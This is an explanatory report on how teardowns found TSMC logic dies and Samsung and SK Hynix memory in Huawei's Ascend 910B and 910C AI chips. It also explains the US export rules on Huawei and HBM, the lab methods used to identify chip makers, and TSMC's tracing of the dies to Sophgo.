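# Foreign-made memory and processor dies in Huawei Ascend chips: what the teardowns show

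## Ascend chips, high-bandwidth memory and the export rules

Ascend is a family of artificial-intelligence (AI) processors designed by HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei. Chinese internet companies and data centres use them to train and run AI models, while most of the world uses Nvidia's graphics processors for this work. Huawei sells Ascend processors as Chinese chips. In 2024 and 2025, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to identify their components, opened two Ascend models. It found processor silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan in both and, in the newer model, memory made by Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. US rules have restricted what foreign factories may supply to Huawei since 2020, so what these findings mean depends on which parts an Ascend chip needs and who could lawfully sell them at the time.

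### Inside the package

Engineers use "chip" to mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is a finished device that holds several dies in one housing. An AI accelerator is a package. Its logic die does the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's parameters and supply them as needed. Each stack consists of DRAM dies, the same basic memory that ordinary computers use, stacked vertically to fit more capacity into a small area.

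The logic die and memory stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries only dense copper wiring. According to the research group Epoch AI, the link between memory and logic needs thousands of tiny, closely packed wires, which the interposer provides over a very short distance. Conventional memory, which connects to the processor across a circuit board, has far less bandwidth (the amount of data it can move per second). A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm², but the interposer also lets designers add computing power to a package by placing two or more logic dies side by side.

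AI work needs this expensive arrangement because a logic die can multiply numbers much faster than any memory can deliver them. *DaVinci*, a slide presentation by Huawei engineers Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019) on the processor design behind Ascend, estimated that a chip doing 512 trillion operations per second would take in 2,048 terabytes of data per second at full speed. HBM supplied about one terabyte per second. The chip has to make up the difference by reusing data held in small, fast memories on the logic die. Faster arithmetic units would not close the gap, and the slide noted that Huawei "can build faster EU, but no way to feed data" (an EU is an execution unit). With too little bandwidth, much of the logic die sits idle. The shortage is worst when a language model writes its answer, because the chip then reads the model's weights from memory over and over.

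SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and Micron of the United States is the third large producer. Two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, have begun to make it, but Epoch AI judged that CXMT's output at the start of 2026 was still too small to support hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. So while Huawei was developing the 910B and 910C, a Chinese designer who wanted large amounts of HBM had to get it from abroad.

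HBM comes in generations. An HBM2 stack moves about 307 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and a stack of HBM2E, an improved HBM2, moves up to about 410 GB/s, going by the industry standards that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, matched to Huawei's specifications. HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4 followed, each faster than the last.

### The 910, 910B and 910C

Huawei (2019) launched the Ascend 910 on 23 August 2019. TSMC made its compute die on a 7-nanometre-class process. Liao and colleagues list eight dies in the package: the 456 mm² compute die, a 168 mm² input/output die, four HBM stacks of 96 mm² each, and two blank dies that only keep the package mechanically even. The silicon next to an Ascend compute die is therefore not always memory. A server specification from CMC Microsystems, a Canadian supplier of research hardware, lists 32 GB of HBM for each 910, or 8 GB per stack.

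Sources disagree about which generation of memory the Ascend 910 used. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* lists four HBM2E stacks but, a few lines later, HBM2 interfaces. The better evidence points to HBM2. Huawei's 2019 slides label the memory "HBM 2.0" and use "HBM2E" only for a future design with 12 stacks. Total bandwidth was 1,228 GB/s, or 307 GB/s per stack, which is the HBM2 rate. TechInsights, which analysed the die, also identified HBM2 interfaces.

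The 910B first appeared in Huawei's technical documents in October 2022, according to CSET. It has fewer active computing cores than the 910 (20 to 25, against 30 to 32), but each core does more. The chip also has twice the memory, with four 16 GB stacks running at 400 GB/s each. That speed is too high for HBM2 but within the range of HBM2E, which Huawei's documentation also names. A cheaper variant, the 910B4, has only two stacks. Like most observers before the 2024 teardown, CSET assumed that SMIC, mainland China's leading contract chipmaker, made the 910B. It also considered whether Huawei had shrunk the logic die to get more dies from SMIC's limited capacity. Epoch AI later put the same die, as used in the 910C, at about 665 mm², almost 50% larger than the 910's, so Huawei did not shrink it. Part of the growth probably came from the shared on-chip memory, which went from 32 MB to 192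 MB.

Huawei's chip names are easy to confuse. The first generation included a "910 B", with a space, which is a different chip from the second-generation 910B. Several technical papers also write plain "Ascend 910" for the 910C. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), for example, uses that name for the processors in a 384-processor system. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu described the CloudMatrix384 as a cloud service built on a machine with up to 384 Ascend 910C processors.

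According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), the 910C joins two 910B logic dies in one package with eight memory stacks, and entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on software for the chip, lists 64 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth per die, which makes 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s for the package. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says instead that the 910C has a single compute die, but the technical papers, written by people who program the hardware, contradict it. The error may come from an earlier change of plan. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the 910C and later 24, the same number as one 910B.

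| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared | Launch, August 2019 | Documents, October 2022 | Mass production, early 2025 |
| Compute dies | 1 (456 mm²) | 1 (about 665 mm²) | 2 (about 665 mm² each) |
| HBM stacks | 4 | 4 (910B4: 2) | 8 |
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 64 GB (910B4: 32 GB) | 128 GB |
| Capacity per stack | 8 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s (910B4: 0.8 TB/s) | 3.2 TB/s |
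| Bandwidth per stack | 307 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| HBM generation | HBM2 | HBM2E | HBM2E |

The 910C compensates for its older generation of memory by using eight stacks of it. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics simulation paper that used several kinds of accelerator, compares the 910C's 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s with an Nvidia chip's 80 GB of HBM3 and 3.35 TB/s. The 910C has more capacity and nearly the same bandwidth, but Huawei needs a great many stacks to achieve this. A single 384-chip system takes 3,072 of them, and Xu said more than 300 such systems had been deployed by September 2025.

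### Who could sell what to whom

The most relevant US laws here are the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. Anyone supplying goods covered by US export rules to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends US export rules to certain items made abroad with particular US technology or software, or in a factory that depends on equipment derived from it. Chip factories around the world use such equipment, so the rule can bind companies in Taiwan or South Korea.

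| Date | What changed | HBM sales to Huawei | HBM sales to Chinese firms not on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates go on the Entity List | US-made HBM needs a licence; Korean-made HBM generally does not | Open |
| 15 May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule covers goods of Huawei's own design | Standard Korean HBM still open | Open |
| 17 August 2020 | Rule extends to standard goods | Licence needed, for Korean HBM too | Open, unless the seller knows that the parts are for Huawei |
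| Mid-September 2020 | TSMC ends shipments to Huawei | Licence needed | Open, on the same condition |
| 7 October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI processors for China | Licence needed | Open, on the same condition |
| 2 December 2024 | US announces HBM controls | Licence needed | Open for four more weeks, on the same condition |
| 31 December 2024 | Sellers must comply with the HBM controls | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused to Chinese-owned firms; narrow exception for slower HBM |

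The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, dates Huawei's listing to 16 May 2019. Some accounts, including CSET's, put it in 2020 and so conflate it with the rule that cut off Huawei's chip supply. The listing alone did not stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which launched the TSMC-made Ascend 910 three months later.

The May 2020 rule closed that gap for chips that Huawei designed. It applied only to goods that a listed Huawei company had developed or produced, or that came directly from Huawei's technology or software. *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, contrasts this condition with the later version. The May rule covered an Ascend logic die made by TSMC but not Samsung's standard memory stacks, which Huawei could still buy for three more months.

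The August 2020 version dropped the condition, so the rule now covered off-the-shelf components. It took effect on 17 August, three days before its formal publication (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei*, 2020). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020), a seller now needed a licence if it knew that its product would go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or if Huawei was a party to the deal in any role, whether as buyer, go-between or end user. TSMC's account fits this timetable. The company told a German news site that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, in a statement printed in heise online's *Surprise*.

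HBM sales to the rest of the Chinese market remained legal for another four years. The October 2022 controls and their 2023 extension covered finished AI processors and chipmaking equipment. They also barred TSMC from making processors above a set performance level for Chinese customers without a licence. But a Korean company could still sell loose HBM stacks to a Chinese chip designer, packaging plant or distributor, provided the customer was not on the Entity List and the seller did not know that Huawei was behind the order.

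Bloomberg revealed the planned HBM controls in August 2024, four months before they took effect. During that time, other Chinese firms could lawfully buy HBM without a licence, but Huawei itself could not. An intermediary that bought stacks in its own name and then passed them to Huawei would have needed a licence for that transfer, even if the Korean seller had known nothing and broken no rule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose report Tom's Hardware quotes, gets the timing right but is wrong to conclude that Huawei had ample time to buy HBM legally.

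The December 2024 rule extended the export controls to the memory itself. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it did this because China's home-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM. A dedicated foreign direct product rule applies the control to Korean stacks, and the control also applies when a Chinese-owned company buys outside China. It covers stacks sold on their own, while memory already packaged with a processor falls under the processor rules.

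The rule controls any HBM whose "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The legal text names no generation, and accounts differ on which ones it covers. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the threshold as "HBM2". The HBM2 in the original Ascend 910 is well above the limit, at about 3.2 GB/s per square millimetre (307 GB/s over 96 mm²). A 400 GB/s stack of the kind in the 910C would have to cover at least 200 mm² to escape control, more than twice the area of the older stack. The agency added that "All HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold", so the rule covers HBM2, HBM2E and everything newer.

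A figure of 3.2 is low enough for the rule's exception, which lets companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries ship HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to China without a licence. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, the stacks must go straight to the packaging site, and the finished package must stay below the performance limits for AI processors. Those limits exclude chips like the Ascend. The main one is a score of 4,800, which for 16-bit arithmetic is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by 16. The fastest 910B, at 400 trillion operations per second, scores 6,400.

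## How a teardown identifies who made a chip

Whether a foreign part in an Ascend chip broke the US rules depends on who made it, when it reached Huawei and through whom. A teardown can identify the maker and usually narrows down the date. It cannot identify the seller, because a chip looks the same no matter who sold it.

### From the product to the bare die

A teardown starts with getting a sample. Heise online reported that TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei server accelerator card, and ground down its Ascend 910B processor. For the 910C, TechInsights (2025) disclosed only that it had received the chip and finished its first analyses by 25 August.

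Labs often X-ray a package before opening it. A computed tomography (CT) scan shows how many dies are inside and roughly how large they are. Technicians then remove the housing with acid, heat or a grinder. In many phones, they also have to lift off the memory, which sits on top of the processor.

The letters and digits often found on a bare logic die usually identify the design, not the factory. HiSilicon's number for the original Ascend 910 is Hi1980. The Kirin 9000s, the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro phone, is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process* describes this marking as similar to those in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021. TSMC made the processors in those older phones, and SMIC made the Kirin 9000s.

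Photographs of a die from above show its floorplan, meaning which circuit blocks the designer used and where they lie. They helped to show that the Kirin 9000s was not simply a renamed Kirin 9000. The two dies are almost the same size, at 107 mm² and 105 mm², but the new chip had processor and graphics cores of Huawei's own design, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*, and the number after "GFCV" had changed. A floorplan is evidence about the design rather than the factory, because a designer can move a design to another factory by reworking the layout.

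To identify the factory, analysts look at the transistors from the side, using a transmission electron microscope and slices thin enough for electrons to pass through. Modern transistors carry current through upright ridges of silicon called fins, and a gate laid across the fins switches the current on and off. One cut shows the fins in profile, and another at right angles to it shows the gates. Analysts can easily cut in the wrong place. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a newer Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The analysts were trying to examine the graphics cores but found a strange pattern of fins, and a chemical analysis showed that they had cut into a neighboring block of on-chip memory.

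### Telling TSMC's process from SMIC's

"7 nm" is a trade name for a class of manufacturing process, and no part of the transistor has that length. TSMC and SMIC both have processes in this class, so analysts tell the two apart by comparing the distances at which structures repeat. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and fin pitch is the distance from one fin to the next. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard blocks of logic. The wiring above the transistors comes in numbered layers, starting with M0 at the bottom, and each has its own pitch. The factory largely fixes the dimensions of the lowest layers for every customer. A designer can arrange the blocks freely but cannot place the gates closer together than the process allows.

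Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed open comparison. They measured the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, against a MediaTek phone processor made on TSMC's N6. N6 is a later version of N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process, and did not directly shrink N7's pitches. The table's figures for N+2, SMIC's previous process, are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
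|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 lines per gate | 3 for every 2 | 3 for every 2 | 1 for 1 |

SMIC's N+3 process came too late for the Ascend 910B, so only SMIC's older processes need comparing with TSMC's. Gates are 63 nm apart on SMIC's N+2 and 57 nm apart on TSMC's N6. Several of the microscope images in the SemiAnalysis teardown are 562.5 nm wide, enough to show about nine gates on N+2 or about ten on N6. Over a hundred gates, the difference adds up to 600 nm, far more than any plausible measuring error.

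The M1 layer is a less reliable clue. SMIC runs three M1 lines for every two gates, whereas TSMC's N6 has one line per gate. But TSMC also used the three-to-two ratio on N7+, its second 7 nm process, which TechInsights identified in the original Ascend 910. An analyst relying on this ratio alone could therefore mistake a TSMC Ascend die for an SMIC one. Transistor density is no more reliable. Ahmad and Wagner put SMIC's N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 at 107.7 million.

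SMIC's first 7 nm process, N+1, had an unusual mix of features by TSMC's standards. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) reviews the TechInsights analysis of a Bitcoin-mining chip made on N+1. The gate and M2 pitches matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process, a generation older, and the fins were further apart. But SMIC already used the single diffusion break, a narrow gap that isolates neighbouring cells, which TSMC introduced only with N7+. TSMC's first 7 nm process had tighter pitches and no such break, and eeNews Europe noted that SMIC's looser gate, fin and metal pitches also distinguished N+1 from N7+.

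heise online listed three possible explanations for the 910B: SMIC had copied TSMC so closely that a lab would confuse them, the dies were old stock, or TSMC was still producing them, directly or through third parties. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* reported many similarities between the two companies' 7 nm processes. Jones thought that SMIC might have adopted elements of TSMC's process but also saw a lot of differences. He expected SMIC to tighten its pitches towards TSMC's, which is possible in principle because TSMC's first 7 nm process, like SMIC's, did not use extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Matching pitches alone would therefore not quite rule out a copy by SMIC.

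A copyist would also have to reproduce the shapes left by a factory's own etching and filling steps, which is much harder. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fins on N+3 are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and have sharper tops. They warn that these numbers come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. Their own N6 sample had a fin pitch of 34 nm, while reference tables for N7 give 33. A one-nanometre difference in a single dimension is weak evidence, so identifying the factory depends on many features that support the same conclusion.

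### Assigning memory to Samsung or SK Hynix

The manufacturer of a memory die is easier to identify, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the DRAM dies they design. A DRAM part number therefore identifies the manufacturer, while a HiSilicon part number identifies only the designer, which relies on another company's factory. In the Kirin 9030 Pro phone, Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung's mark, SEC, on the memory dies and identified the part as K4L2E165YD, a 12-gigabit die from the generation Samsung calls 1a.

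Relabelling a package changes the print on the outside but not the dies inside, so measuring the dies helps to check the label. Each generation of DRAM stores a characteristic number of bits per square millimetre, so a die's capacity divided by its area should fit the maker and generation its marking implies. Ahmad and Wagner ran this check on a memory package marked as made by CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. Using die sizes from X-ray images, they calculated a density of about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre, which fitted CXMT's own process.

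An HBM stack takes more cutting to examine than a phone's memory. Analysts can slice through the stack to count and measure the layers, or separate the dies to photograph the markings. Either method identifies only the stack they opened. Ahmad and Wagner, for example, found Samsung memory in some of the 16 GB phones they bought and CXMT memory in others of the same model. The 910C also had two memory suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

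### What the dates on a chip mean

Factories print each layer of a chip's circuits with a stencil called a mask. Designers often write a year into the mask pattern, and every die made with that mask carries the year, even if the factory is still using the mask five years later. The mask year therefore dates the design and gives the earliest time the die could exist.

The date code on a finished part is usually four digits, two for the year and two for the week. On a memory package, it shows roughly when the memory maker completed the product. An assembly code on the outside of a processor package shows when, and often in which lot, a packaging plant joined the dies inside. The dies may have been in storage for years before that. These codes don't show when a part was bought, and they don't change when a distributor resells it.

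A part must have reached its buyer after its maker started producing it and before the packaging plant sealed it in, so those two dates limit when it could have been delivered. The production date alone can sometimes rule out an explanation. The Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro belongs to a generation that has shipped in volume only since 2022, so Huawei cannot have bought it before the US cut the company off in 2020. When a maker has sold the same part for many years, the range of possible delivery dates is wide, and the teardown leaves most of the dispute open.

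Codes can also be wrong or misleading. The Kirin 9000s in the Mate 60 Pro carried the stamp 2035, which reads as week 35 of 2020. PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* reports that a commentator on X took this to mean Huawei had relabelled old 5 nm processors from TSMC. But TechInsights had measured the die and found its dimensions larger than those it had seen on 5 nm chips and smaller than on SMIC's 14 nm process. The gate, fin and metal pitches pointed to 7 nm. These measurements deserve more trust than the stamp, because if the stamp were a true date, SMIC would have had its second 7 nm process running about two years before TechInsights reported finding the first.

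### Two Huawei devices from 2023

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 without prior announcement. TechInsights examined it within a day and concluded from "various identifying features on the die" that SMIC had made the processor. Most of the other components were also Chinese. The memory was foreign, which TechInsights considered an isolated case, according to Air Freight News' *SK Hynix investigating use of its chips in new Huawei phone*.

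TechInsights' *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) gives the part numbers. The DRAM die, H583TD64M, had turned up in a Lenovo phone in 2021, in a Xiaomi phone in 2022 and in two other Huawei phones earlier in 2023, so it was on the Chinese market for at least two years before the Mate 60 Pro. Production may have begun earlier, since the Lenovo phone was only the first place where TechInsights had seen the die. The storage chip is a better clue to timing because it uses SK Hynix's 176-layer flash memory. The company unveiled that memory in December 2020, after the supply cut-off, so Huawei could hardly have stocked up on it beforehand.

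SK Hynix denied any part in this. It said it had stopped doing business with Huawei when the US restrictions came in and had opened an investigation. Daum's *SK hynix denies chip supply to China’s Huawei* adds that the company reported the find to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. According to The Korea Times (2024), its vice chairman, Park Jung-ho, told reporters that there had been "absolutely no business" with Huawei and that the company still had to check which type of DRAM the phone contained.

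The Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone... Samsung Memory Can't Be Assured Either* gives two possible sources, stock from before the sanctions or purchases from Chinese distributors. The age of the flash memory makes distributors the more likely source. If the parts came from distributors, SK Hynix's denial could also be true, since it could lawfully sell to a distributor without knowing that Huawei was involved. But the distributor explanation is inferred from a product's launch date. The teardown did not identify a distributor, and TechCentral reported at the time that it was unclear how Huawei had obtained the parts.

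The second device, the Qingyun L540 laptop, came out at the end of 2023 with a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9006C. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concluded "with high confidence" that TSMC had made the chip, which some observers had thought was another advance by SMIC. The chip had the same wiring stack and process as the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, and a packaging plant had assembled it in week 35 of 2020. Huawei and TSMC did not comment when Bloomberg asked, according to the South China Morning Post.

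That week ran from 24 to 30 August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC says its shipments to Huawei ended. This time nothing on the die contradicted the stamp, because Huawei was already selling TSMC-made 5 nm processors in 2020. A direct delivery before the deadline explains everything the lab found, without an intermediary. The laptop is the best documented case of Huawei keeping foreign silicon for about three years and then selling it in a new product, so a TSMC die in a new Huawei device does not prove a recent purchase. The laptop also does not show that the dies in the Ascend 910B came from the same stockpile.

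### How much a few samples can prove

One opened package is enough to prove that Huawei has used a TSMC die or a Samsung stack, but it is very weak evidence of how much of the production contains them. Suppose a lab picks *n* packages at random and finds the same maker's part in all of them. If a share *p* of all packages contained another maker's part instead, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability is 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

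| Packages opened, all from one maker | Largest share from other makers still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if ten packages all contained dies from the same maker, up to a quarter of production could still come from other makers. heise online's account of the 910B describes one card and one processor, which would put that limit at 95%. The eight memory stacks in a 910C are not eight independent samples, because a packaging plant probably takes the stacks for one package from the same delivery, so they resemble each other more than stacks from different months would. Eight stacks from one maker would lower the limit to 31% if they were independent, but it would stay at 95% if they all came from one tray.

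The formula also applies only to random samples, and teardown labs can't sample Huawei's output at random. They buy what dealers will sell, often soon after launch, when clients and journalists are most interested. Early units may contain old stock, and later ones may contain parts from a different supplier. Two cards from one dealer may well come from the same lot. Most Ascend chips go to the data centres of large Chinese customers, so those that reach a laboratory in Canada may have got there by an unusual route.

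Phones are easier to sample, and Free Malaysia Today's *Huawei used S. Korea's Hynix memory tech in Mate 60 phones* (2023) reports that TechInsights took apart several Mate 60 devices and found the same SK Hynix memory. Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei* recounts a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that Huawei had also obtained memory from Samsung, Kioxia and Micron. Samsung replied that it had not traded with Huawei since the 2020 sanctions. Finding SK Hynix parts in a few phones could not show whether Huawei also had memory from the other suppliers.

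### What the public can see

TechInsights' business is selling reports. For SMIC's first 7 nm chip, it offered subscribers four separate reports, on the floorplan, the process, the sequence of manufacturing steps and how SMIC compares with TSMC. The public page on the Ascend 910 floorplan gives the marking, the process and the type of memory interface in three sentences. The public article on the Mate 60 Pro's memory shows photographs of the packages, but only paying users can see the photographs of the die markings. The first results on the 910C went to early-access subscribers.

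Most people who cite teardown findings have never seen the measurements. Jones had seen them but declined to publish the exact pitches and told readers to buy the report. eeNews Europe complained that the open documents on SMIC's process left out the M1 pitch, one of the key figures. Much of what the public knows about Huawei's chips comes from Bloomberg, which commissioned the phone and laptop teardowns and reported their conclusions. TechInsights has good reason to be accurate, since its customers include chip companies that can check its claims about their own products. But outsiders have to rely on the firm's word and a journalist's summary to judge how sure it is about a particular 910C stack.

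For phone chips, this is changing. SemiAnalysis opened a rival laboratory in Oregon and published a large part of its Kirin 9030 measurements for free in June 2026. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, and it criticised TechInsights for underinvesting and said that TechInsights was up for sale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* notes that nobody has officially confirmed the sale. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the reviewer Geekerwan took apart Huawei's next phone processor in October 2026.

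### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025 China put TechInsights and 13 other foreign firms and organisations on its unreliable entity list, its counterpart to the US Entity List. According to China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), those listed may not import from or export to China or make new investments there, and organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with them, in particular by sending them data or sensitive information. The ban on dealings inside China went further than earlier listings, which had mostly stopped at trade and investment, according to the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025).

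The Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, gave the same reasons for listing the whole group: military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not mention Huawei, but Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) connected the listing with TechInsights' work on Huawei's chips, which is the obvious reading. A month later, China softened its measures against some US companies, but China Daily's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) names only listings from March and April 2025. Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* counts nine TechInsights subsidiaries among the targets and shows no end date for the October measure.

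For a teardown firm, the ban on dealings matters most. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells TechInsights an Ascend card now breaks Chinese law, as does an engineer there who sends it a data sheet. The ban covers organisations and individuals within China, so it does not apply to a buyer abroad who already owns a Huawei product. Phone teardowns continued after the listing. On 11 December 2025, two months after it took effect, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported on the processor of the new Mate 80 Pro Max.

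Although TechInsights had its 910C six weeks before the listing, later Ascend models will probably reach foreign laboratories more slowly and in smaller numbers, which will make the sampling problem worse. Any traveller can carry a phone out of China, but accelerators sit in servers whose owners have good reason not to anger Huawei or the ministry.

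## The processor dies: TSMC silicon in the 910B and 910C

In 2024 TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card for servers, and found that TSMC had made the logic die of its Ascend 910B processor. This surprised most observers, who had assumed that SMIC supplied the 910B after TechInsights traced the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone to SMIC.

The finding became public through a leak. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* relied on people who knew of the unpublished report, and TechInsights declined to comment. For the first days, the public had only an anonymous description of a laboratory result from at least one opened accelerator. Bloomberg suggested the die might mean that China could not yet make enough advanced chips of its own, a doubt US officials had often raised about SMIC. The teardown could not settle that, but it raised the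 question of how Huawei had obtained a TSMC die when TSMC had been forbidden to supply the company for four years.

### Three explanations for one die

The explanations heise online had listed were still possible: old stock, supply through another company, or an SMIC copy close enough to mislead the laboratory. Each would show up differently in TSMC's records.

| Explanation | Maker the lab would name | TSMC's records | Date of manufacture |
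|---|---|---|---|
| Stock from before the cut-off | TSMC | Orders from Huawei's own chip subsidiary | September 2020 or earlier |
| Supply through an intermediary | TSMC | Orders from some other customer | Probably after September 2020 |
| Close copy by SMIC | TSMC, by mistake | No orders for this die | Any time |

Huawei could plausibly have built a stockpile. It reportedly bought chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and its Qingyun L540 laptop was known to use TSMC silicon that had been kept for later sale. TSMC was also making the original Ascend 910 before the cut-off.

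The 910B does not contain the 910's die. Published photographs discussed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show that the two dies have different layouts and that the 910B's is much larger, so Huawei could not have built the 910B from leftover 910 dies. To stockpile 910B dies, Huawei would have had to finish the new design and get TSMC to produce it in quantity by mid-September 2020, less than 13 months after launching the 910. It would then have waited two years before mentioning the chip in its technical documents. Bloomberg could not establish whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the US cut it off. This schedule is possible, but nothing else suggests that Huawei met it.

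A close SMIC copy of TSMC's process was the least likely explanation from the start. TechInsights had told the two companies' processes apart in the Kirin 9000s a year earlier, and SMIC did not match TSMC's gate spacing in a Huawei product until N+3, in late 2025. TechInsights could have mistaken an SMIC-made 910B for TSMC's work only if SMIC had a second 7 nm process, closer to TSMC's, that nobody had seen in any other product.

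heise online objected that TSMC would notice what it was making, whether Huawei or a front company placed the order. The exception would be a design so new that TSMC could not connect it with the Ascend 910, which it had also manufactured. The die photographs suggest that the 910B was such a design, which counts against the dies being old stock and weakens the main objection to supply through an intermediary.

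According to Bloomberg, officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security met TSMC executives in mid-October 2024 and asked, among other things, whether third-party distributors might give China access to restricted technology. One person familiar with the meeting called it collaborative and said the TechInsights report did not come up.

### How TSMC found the customer

A contract chipmaker makes masks from each customer's layout files, so it can compare a die from an opened product with those files and identify the customer that ordered it. TSMC has not published its comparison, but it acted within days of the news. The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* reported that TSMC had found one of its chips in a Huawei product, stopped shipments to the customer that had ordered it, and told the US and Taiwanese authorities.

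The newspaper did not name the customer. Its relationship with Huawei and the size of its orders were unknown, and it was not yet certain that the dies TechInsights had found came through the same company. Reports soon identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining hardware. In April 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Japan Times (2025), that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend 910B. It cited two people familiar with the US Commerce Department's investigation of TSMC's work for Sophgo. According to these sources, TechSpot reported, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which gave them to TSMC.

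In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said it had notified the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that "one type of its customer's chip" might have reached a restricted entity or gone into that entity's product. It said it had been answering the authorities' requests for information and documents ever since. TSMC did not name Sophgo or Huawei, but it did confirm that the suspect chip belonged to a customer's order. That does not fit the explanations that SMIC copied the chip or that TSMC delivered it to Huawei before the cut-off.

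The public evidence is weaker for what happened between Sophgo and Huawei. No published invoice or shipping record shows the dies changing hands. In a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a Huawei "front company" that ordered the wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, relied on published analysis, not on documents from either firm. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 on the same suspicion.

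The usual estimate of the purchases, about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers, comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It also estimates that the wafers yielded 2.9 million dies. Moolenaar's letter repeats the $500 million figure and cites the same article, so it is not an independent estimate.

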